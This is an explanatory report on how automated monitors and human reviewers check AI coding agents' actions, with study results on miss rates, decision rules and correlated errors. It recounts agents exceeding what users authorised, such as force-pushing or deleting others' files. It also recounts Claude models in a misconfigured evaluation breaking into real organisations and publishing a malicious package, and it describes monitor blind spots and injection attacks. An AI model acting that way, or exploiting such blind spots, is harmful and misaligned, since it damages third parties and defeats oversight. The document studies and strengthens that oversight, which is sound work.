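# Who has the final say when an automated monitor and a human reviewer disagree about an AI system's action

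## How a monitor and a reviewer come to disagree

AI agents are programs that use language models to act on a computer with little supervision. They run commands, edit files, send data over networks and change systems that other people rely on. Companies that deploy agents usually use both automated monitors and human reviewers to check whether these actions are harmful. A monitor, which is often a language model itself, can check nearly every action. Reviewers check some actions too, either before or after they run, but can examine only a small share carefully. Sometimes a monitor and a reviewer reach opposite verdicts on the same action, and one verdict has to prevail.

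Coding agents have made this an everyday matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a monitor now checks them instead by default in new interactive sessions. Volume is one reason for the shift. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with AI agents behind more than 80% of the growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

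### From proposed action to human review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. In auto mode, the setting in which a monitor replaces most requests for human approval, the command has to pass a fixed series of checks before it runs.

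The system first checks written rules, in which the user or their organisation may have allowed a type of command, forbidden it, or required a person's approval for it. Of the remaining actions, those that only read data or edit files in the working folder mostly run without further checks. The deletion does neither, so it goes to the monitor. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second pass reasons at length about the same material and often allows it. Anthropic's monitor should stop the deletion, because it is irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

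A flag is the monitor's verdict that an action should be blocked or reviewed. The agent first receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route on its own. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also approve a blocked action from a list of recent blocks.

Claude Code's filter gives a bare yes or no. Other monitors produce a suspicion score, which rises with the likelihood that an action is harmful, and flag any action whose score reaches a threshold. Meta's system, RADAR, ranks code changes by their risk of causing trouble, chiefly a production incident. The threshold depends on where the change came from. For changes that people write, only the safest 5% qualify for automatic approval. The figure is 20% for most of Meta's AI-run maintenance tasks and 50% for tasks with a strong safety record.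 A change at the 30th percentile of risk therefore goes to a person if it came from most maintenance tasks, but can go live unread if it came from one with a strong safety record, provided it passes several other automated checks. The score is a prediction, but somebody chose the threshold by deciding how much risk to accept and how much people should have to read. A lower threshold interrupts people more often over harmless changes but lets fewer harmful ones through.

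Some disagreement is built in because the monitor and the person judge different material. Anthropic gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands so that neither persuasive prose nor hostile text in a file can sway the monitor's decision. This also removes useful context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search result or made it up. The monitor also has to infer what the user meant by "clean up", which the user already knows. Anthropic examined harmful actions that the monitor had wrongly allowed, and in most of them the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

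The person has better information than the monitor on that question, but may well know less about what a command will actually do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent monitor for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One reason it gives for building the monitor is that users approve commands whose consequences they do not fully understand.

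### Review before and review after

In the branch example, every check comes before the command runs, so any disagreement is about whether to run it. Much review happens after the AI has acted. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits files freely and the developer reads the changes afterwards. Reviewing late does little harm here, because version control keeps the earlier text and a developer who objects can restore it.

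Other actions cannot be undone after a reviewer objects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill that were supposed to run without internet access. A misconfiguration left the connection open, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. By then one model had published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems had downloaded and run it within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins. All that remained was to notify the victims and help them repair the damage.

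Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since added a monitor that steps in when a model tries to break out of the test environment. The monitor blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The four combinations of verdicts

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 9 of the harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The harmful action it fails to flag is a miss, and the harmless actions it flags are false alarms. The same terms apply to human reviewers, so a reviewer who allows one of the 9 harmful actions the monitor flagged has also made a miss.

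| | Reviewer judges the action harmless | Reviewer judges the action harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Monitor flags it** (about 109 actions) | Disagreement: the reviewer clears the flag. Correct for the 100 false alarms, a miss for the other 9 | Agreement that the action should not run |
| **Monitor does not flag it** (about 9,891 actions) | Agreement that the action may run. Both are wrong if it is the tenth harmful one | Disagreement: the reviewer objects to something the monitor allowed |

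A monitor and a reviewer can agree and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. When they disagree, people see far more cases where the reviewer clears a flagged action than cases where the reviewer objects to an unflagged one. A flag puts an action in front of a person, or at least on a list, so reviewers clear flags routinely and leave a record. An unflagged action normally runs without anyone looking at it. A reviewer would have to look at it to object, and nothing in the process prompts anyone to do so.

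In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without approval, and the monitor never examined them. It examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after 3 it stopped and asked the user. The agent therefore brought 3 cases to a person, while 9,993 actions ran. The snapshot does not include a count of harmful actions among the 9,993, and the monitor's verdicts are not enough to produce one.

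The evidence about monitors has the same blind spot. To test its own monitor on real misbehaviour, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes any overstep that nobody noticed. If unnoticed oversteps are also harder to recognise, the miss rates from this set, reported in the next section, may be too low.

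Even a deliberate search can miss relevant cases. Anthropic's July review relied on an automated search for test runs that might have had internet access, and the search missed some of them. The company found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. The direct remedy is a random audit, in which people review a sample of unflagged actions.

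Re-examining the flags that reviewers dismissed can show that some were correct. In 2026 Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Those flags concerned training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) rather than an agent's actions, but the disagreement followed the same pattern. A monitor flagged a problem, a person overruled it, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

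### Why most flags are wrong

In the running example, only 9 of the monitor's 109 flags (about 8%) are correct, even though it catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only about 1% of harmless ones.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, which here is 1 in 1,000. A harmful action is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90% against 1%), but there are 999 times as many harmless actions. The monitor therefore flags about 9 harmful actions for every 100 harmless ones. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, nearly half of the same monitor's flags would be correct. If only one action were harmful, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

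So a monitor can be useful even if few of its flags are correct. In the example, a flagged action has about an 8% chance of being harmful, eighty times the average of 0.1%, which is a very good reason to look at it. Meta's risk score is a weaker signal. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of code changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents, which makes a flagged change six times as risky as the average one. If 1 change in 1,000 caused an incident (an assumed figure), a person reading 1,000 flagged changes would come across about 6 that did.

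A reviewer who clears all 109 flags without reading them is right 100 times, or 92% of the time, but lets all 9 harmful actions run. A careful reviewer who stops only the 9 harmful actions also clears 92% of the flags. So does a reviewer who stops 9 flagged actions at random, who would on average catch fewer than one of the harmful ones. The clearance rate alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is reading carefully. Careless reviewers don't learn from daily experience to be more careful either, because most of the flags they see turn out to be false alarms.

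A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve permission prompts by reflex. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refused only harmful actions would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may, but better evidence comes from the company's own experiment with paid testers, most of whom approved a plainly dangerous command planted among the prompts.

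Real base rates can be far lower than 1 in 1,000. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, spread over seven runs, and nothing else as serious. That is more than a million flagged transcripts for each harmful run. The finding that there was no fifth incident therefore also rests largely on an automated monitor's judgment.

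### Three powers in one phrase

"Final say" can mean the power to block an action that the other checker would allow, or to release one that the other would stop. It can also mean the power to set the rules in advance by deciding which actions may never run, which always need a person, and where the threshold lies. In the running example, the power to release matters for the 109 flagged actions, and the power to block matters for the 9,891 others, one of which is harmful.

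A person can hold one of these without the rest. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes soft denials, which the user can lift by naming the exact action, from hard denials, which no message can lift. "Force-push this branch", an instruction to overwrite the shared copy of some code, is specific enough to lift a soft denial, but "clean up the repo" is not. To get past a hard denial, such as the built-in rule against sending private data outside the organisation, the user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Separate deny rules apply in every mode, and neither the monitor nor the user can override them. An ask rule sends every matching action to a person, and the monitor cannot approve the action in that person's place.

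In Codex a person's power to release is only partial. A user can approve an action that the monitor refused, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the monitor. The monitor takes the approval into account and can refuse again if policy puts that type of refusal beyond the user's reach. (OpenAI calls this monitor a "reviewer", though no person is involved.)

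The person who sets the policy is often an administrator who never sees the action. In Codex, an organisation's policy takes precedence over the user's own. In Claude Code, by contrast, a developer cannot delete the organisation's soft denials but can add an exception that overrides one, and Anthropic warns that only deny rules make a firm boundary. Claude Code's monitor also ignores its own settings when they are in a project's folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions.

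## How often each checker catches harmful actions by AI agents

Whether either checker should be able to overrule the other depends partly on how often each is right. Anthropic published the largest direct comparison in August 2026, along with its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

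The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed, so both stopped 137 and both let 110 through. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a second check by these testers would have added very little.

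People also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Some who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

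The published results cover only the dangerous prompt. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the monitor refused the harmless prompts around it, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic test, described below, provides this rate for the monitor. For people, real use gives a rough upper limit. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, so even if every rejection were a mistake, people would rarely block harmless commands; their weakness is failing to catch harmful actions.

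A bigger limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had nothing at stake and lacked the knowledge that gives a real user an advantage, such as what a database is for and whether anyone still needs it. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous. Many actions are harmful only because the user did not want them, and the experiment has little bearing on those.

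Every tester also judged alone, without a warning from a monitor. In a deployed system, a person often sees an action because the monitor has flagged it. The experiment cannot show whether such a flag would have raised the 13.6% figure or whether people would have dismissed the flag.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in production. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the action and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

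Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the pipeline flags one mode more often than the other. For example, if it flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions (invented figures), serious harm would occur in 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic's article gives no flagging rates. Auto mode will also look safer than it is if the grader misses the same harmful actions that the monitor missed.

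Nor did anyone assign users to a mode at random. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. They may also not have been reviewing much of it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to admit almost anything. Some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may therefore have come from commands that no person saw. That counts against manual mode as people actually use it, but it isn't evidence about a reviewer's judgment. (Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on.)

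The production figures agree with the experiment in direction, but they do not establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### Where people do better

According to Anthropic, the same users reject 3% of command prompts and 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The difference shows that people object when they can answer the question, and a plan describes the work in terms they can compare with what they wanted. Neither rate measures how often users catch harmful actions, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

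An experiment with everyday tasks supports this reading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. A group of 34 participants, who approved or refused each action individually, stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

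Yan also had a model judge the same 18 actions in advance. It flagged all 7 cases of overreach, a larger share than the people caught, but also flagged 3 of the 11 necessary actions, a false alarm rate of 27% against about 6% for the people. The model judged each action only once, so one different verdict on a necessary action would change its false alarm rate by 9 percentage points. A second group of people saw only the ten actions the model had flagged, and approved 46.1% of the overreach among them.

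Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, not 50 or more. Each prompt described in plain language the data, recipient or sum of money involved, whereas someone reading a shell command has to work that out. Yan also measured overreach, and an action can exceed the task without being dangerous. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have thought helpful. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68% of the overreach. It stopped 79% of the public posts about travel.

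### What the monitors miss

Anthropic measured its monitor's errors before the comparison with testers. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the fast filter needlessly blocked 8.5%, or about 850, and the slower second pass cut that to 0.4%, or about 40. But the second pass can only turn blocks into approvals, so it also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real oversteps that Anthropic had collected and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

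The monitor missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17%. With a sample that small, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the monitor misread what the user had consented to. In some cases, it took a request as slight as "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) to cover force-pushing. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

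Anthropic called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully approves each action. After the tester study, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But it is hard to know who is careful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, first examined 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing.

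Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review, the monitor in OpenAI's Codex, approved 99.1% of a sample of real, user-approved requests to act outside the sandbox. The remaining 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right every time, which is doubtful because users approve nearly everything. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far by sending data where it should not, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

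These results do not show that OpenAI's monitor is better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. The catch rate also depends on what counts as harm. OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review, stopped 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used hostile text to run code or extract data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, but its researchers often agreed with the monitor's assessment that the additional misses were not serious.

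Catching deliberate attacks is a separate test from catching honest overreach. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved its monitor, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

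Some tests measure the agent and its monitor together, which can make the monitor look more effective than it is. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, hid hostile instructions in material that agents read while working. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's safeguards had more attacks to stop with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review.

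Checkers may not stay as accurate as they have been, because newer models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an assessment by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates by choosing harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or cancelling stale jobs. Permitted and forbidden targets are close together, and many requests do not make clear which are which. For scoring, a fixed rule behind each request determines which targets are permitted.

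Claude Code attempted 142 changes that broke those rules, and 115 of them (81%) ran. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which never go to the monitor. The monitor examined the other 91 forbidden changes and allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of 69 permitted changes (32%). Turning auto mode on raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to test the boundary of what the user had allowed.

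Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| Monitor | Test | Harmful or forbidden actions missed | Harmless or permitted actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
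| Claude Code | Planted dangerous commands, Anthropic | 11% | not reported |
| Claude Code | Real oversteps and real traffic, Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues (examined actions only) | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Synthetic oversteps and real traffic, Trębacz and colleagues | 10% | 0.9% |
| Codex | Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 93% | 10% |
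| Qwen Code | Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 80% | 31% |

On the ambiguous requests, the Codex and Qwen Code monitors blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for either monitor or for Claude Code's. The samples were small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, and verdicts varied when the same action was judged again. Claude Code's monitor judged those 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

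The monitors missed forbidden actions mainly because they hadn't been shown the rules. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The scoring rule permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership, and the monitor approves deleting a colleague's files. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the monitors judge the same actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex, and each monitor blocked only 2% or 3% of permitted actions.

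More capable monitors did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of Codex's 84 forbidden actions, while the smaller model that Codex normally uses missed 77. Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and the user's intention. The two findings are compatible because a model can judge the available evidence better and still not know a rule that nobody has stated. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses to 1 in 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

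The Codex monitor, which rates the user's authorisation and the risk separately, did not always follow a stated rule. In one run it identified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, nearly always with a remark that the effect was small, contained or reversible.

Neither research team tested people on these requests. There is good reason to ask the user, who would know whose files they had meant. A security reviewer elsewhere in the company would often have no more information than the monitor had. Stating the rule at the outset may work better than either check. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs.

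### What each checker can see

Anthropic withholds the results of earlier commands from its monitor to defend against hostile text. Yang and colleagues measured how many more forbidden actions a monitor can miss under such a restriction. For example, an instruction to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier search. They ran a common checking procedure with nine models. It missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when given the rules without the earlier results, and 4% when given both. The results helped only when the monitor had a rule to apply. Adding them under the original requests left overall misses at about 60%.

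Anthropic's monitor performed worse on the real oversteps when it was given both the command results and the agent's own explanations. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A version given only commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested. These tests do not isolate the effect of command results, because the monitor received them together with the agent's explanations.

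The company has since adopted a compromise. Before code leaves the machine, the monitor receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved work, it receives a description of what would be lost. The Codex monitor receives more information, including shortened command results, and can look things up itself, but it cannot change anything.

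A human reviewer usually sees a command and has to infer its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or exposed files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt had not conveyed what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. The reports show how a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because people don't file reports when a prompt works.

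Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what data an agent used or what else it did in the background. How closely they looked depended on the task's importance, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

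Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their experimental file system keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has seen which files were altered, deleted or renamed. It also asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive, because a leak can't be undone. The user can then decide whether to keep the changes without having to predict what a script will do to their files.

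## Decision rules for a disagreement

In Anthropic's tester study, the monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%. Together, they could stop 90% of those commands or only 13%, depending on how a company settles their disagreements.

A company can give the final say to the reviewer or to the monitor. It can also let either one block an action, require both to agree before blocking it, or decide case by case which one has authority. The table gives the error rates under each rule. The monitor misses a share m of harmful actions and flags a share a of harmless ones. For the reviewer, these shares are h and b. The formulas assume that the two err independently, so neither is more likely to misjudge an action that the other has misjudged.

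| Rule | Harmful actions that get through | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human verdict final | Those the reviewer misses | h | b |
| Monitor verdict final | Those the monitor misses | m | a |
| Either may block | Only those that both miss | mh | a + b − ab |
| Both must agree to block | Those that at least one of them misses | m + h − mh | ab |
| Case by case | Those missed by whichever checker has authority | from mh to m + h − mh | from ab to a + b − ab |

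Letting either checker block an action reduces misses but adds false alarms, while requiring both to agree before blocking does the opposite. Only assigning each case to one checker can reduce both kinds of error, and it does so only if the cases go to the checker that is right about them.

The differences are large in the running example, where 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. Suppose a fairly careful reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones (invented figures).

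| Rule | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked | Actions a person must read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human verdict final | 2 | about 500 | 10,000 |
| Monitor verdict final | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Either may block | 0.2 | about 595 | 9,891 |
| Both must agree to block | 2.8 | 5 | 109 |

Companies seldom give people a real power to block, because someone would have to read every action that the monitor allows (see the last column). When a company says that a human has the final say, it often means that a person sees only the flagged actions and may release them. That person can undo wrongful blocks but can't catch anything that the monitor missed. This is the rule "both must agree to block", and in the example it lets more harmful actions through than the monitor would alone.

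However, if people clear the false alarms, a company can set a lower threshold for flagging, and the monitor then misses less. Whether this combination is safer than a monitor working alone at a higher threshold depends on how many of the additional correct flags the reviewer upholds.

Real products combine these rules. In Claude Code, for example, a hard denial makes the monitor's verdict final, while an ask rule leaves the decision to the person.

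### The rules applied to the tester study

Anthropic's published counts show how many of the 1,053 dangerous commands each rule would have stopped. Both checkers stopped 137, only the monitor stopped 800, only the tester stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

If either the monitor or the human reviewer could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), 6 more than the monitor alone. If both had to agree to block, they would have stopped 137 (13.0%). Assigning each decision to one of them case by case would have stopped somewhere between 137 and 943. Even perfect assignment could have added only the same 6 commands to the monitor's total, so on these commands it could improve on letting either one block only by producing fewer false alarms.

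These results are an extrapolation, because every tester judged alone and not under any of these rules. Under "both must agree to block", the monitor's flag might make a reviewer more careful, so the 13.0% is a poor forecast of what reviewers of flagged commands would achieve. But however attentive they were, those reviewers could not have stopped more than the 937 commands the monitor flagged. Under "either may block", a reviewer who knew a monitor was also checking might pay less attention. The counts cover only dangerous commands, so they don't measure how many safe commands each rule would block.

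### When both checkers make the same mistake

Independence is a convenient assumption and usually a false one, since some actions are hard for everybody to judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It holds for any two checkers, and in the notation used here it reads:

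joint miss rate = mh + ρ × √(m(1 − m)) × √(h(1 − h))

The first term is the joint miss rate expected by chance. In the second, ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and rises as their errors coincide more often. The joint rate cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates. Two checkers that miss 10% and 5% of harmful actions will jointly miss 0.5% if their errors are independent, but 5%, ten times as many, if the other checker also misses everything the better one misses.

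Correlation between the monitor's and the reviewer's misses raises the overall miss rate under "either may block", where that rate is the joint rate, the rate at which both miss the same action. Correlation lowers the overall miss rate under "both must agree to block", where it is m + h minus the joint rate, because more of the reviewer's misses fall on actions that the monitor would have let through anyway. The same formula applies to false alarms, with a and b in place of m and h.

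In the tester study, if the testers' errors had been independent of the monitor's, about 100 commands would have passed both checks, and 110 did. The correlation between their errors was only about 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14 because the testers missed so much. With independent errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of the monitor's 116 misses instead of 6, still a small gain.

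Correlated errors matter much more when the reviewer is more careful. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to people and to AI models. Some were about whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. People's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, and the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, correlated with each other at 0.60.

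In the running example, the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer 20%. A correlation of 0.41 raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 6.9%, so the reviewer catches about 3 in 10 of the monitor's misses instead of 8 in 10. At 0.60, the joint rate is 9.2%, and the second checker catches fewer than 1 in 10. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models often fail, so the correlations may differ for agent actions. Still, the results suggest that a person is a more useful second checker than another model of the same accuracy.

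### Errors that a monitor shares with the agent

The agent is a kind of checker, because it has already treated the action as acceptable by proposing it. If the monitor is a similar model, it may approve a harmful action for the same reason the agent chose it.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are lenient towards models like themselves. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers that a range of other models gave to exam questions. They also gave the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure true accuracy and the overlap in mistakes. Their similarity measure discounts the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance.

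Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). The relationship weakened but persisted after they controlled for accuracy, so it probably isn't only because similar models are better.

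A study of 130 models found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that errors are especially correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture.

Neither study tested monitors of agent actions. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause, and that their similarity measure needs multiple-choice questions. Exam questions also have fixed answers, while a monitor often has to judge what a user meant. Still, the mechanism is consistent with Anthropic's test of its monitor, which missed 17% of real oversteps, chosen by the agent itself, and 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. Some of that gap could arise because the agent and the monitor misread the user's request in the same way, but it could also reflect the difference in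 subject, since judging consent may be harder than recognising a leak.

Taking the monitor from a different model family may do little to stop both models from making the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, which judged whether statements were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false statements that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

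Correlation accounted for only about half of the models' shared errors, and their individual error rates accounted for the rest. Two checkers that each miss 20% of harmful actions, with a correlation of 0.3, jointly miss 8.8%. If each misses 10% and the correlation rises to 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. More capable models can therefore make more similar mistakes and still jointly miss fewer harmful actions. Disagreement between them becomes less informative, though, because the second checker catches only 45% of the first one's misses, down from 56%. A company choosing a monitor should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its model family, and should not treat agreement between monitor and agent as strong evidence that an action is safe.

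Shared errors are hard to measure because nobody flags them. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no human labels. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The test misses cases where both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, so it gives only a minimum for shared errors. For models that rarely contradict themselves, that minimum can be close to zero however many errors they share.

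### What a power to release is worth

Letting a reviewer release flagged actions removes some wrongful blocks but adds some misses. This is worthwhile if the wrongful blocks removed would do more harm than the misses added. The break-even point is the number of wrongful blocks removed divided by the number of misses added, which is how many times worse a miss must be than a wrongful block for the two harms to be equal.

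In the running example, the monitor flags 9 harmful and 100 harmless actions. The careful reviewer clears 95 of the harmless ones and wrongly clears 20% of the harmful ones, or 1.8 on average. Releasing the actions the reviewer clears is therefore better than blocking them if a missed harmful action is less than about 53 times as bad as a wrongful block (95 ÷ 1.8).

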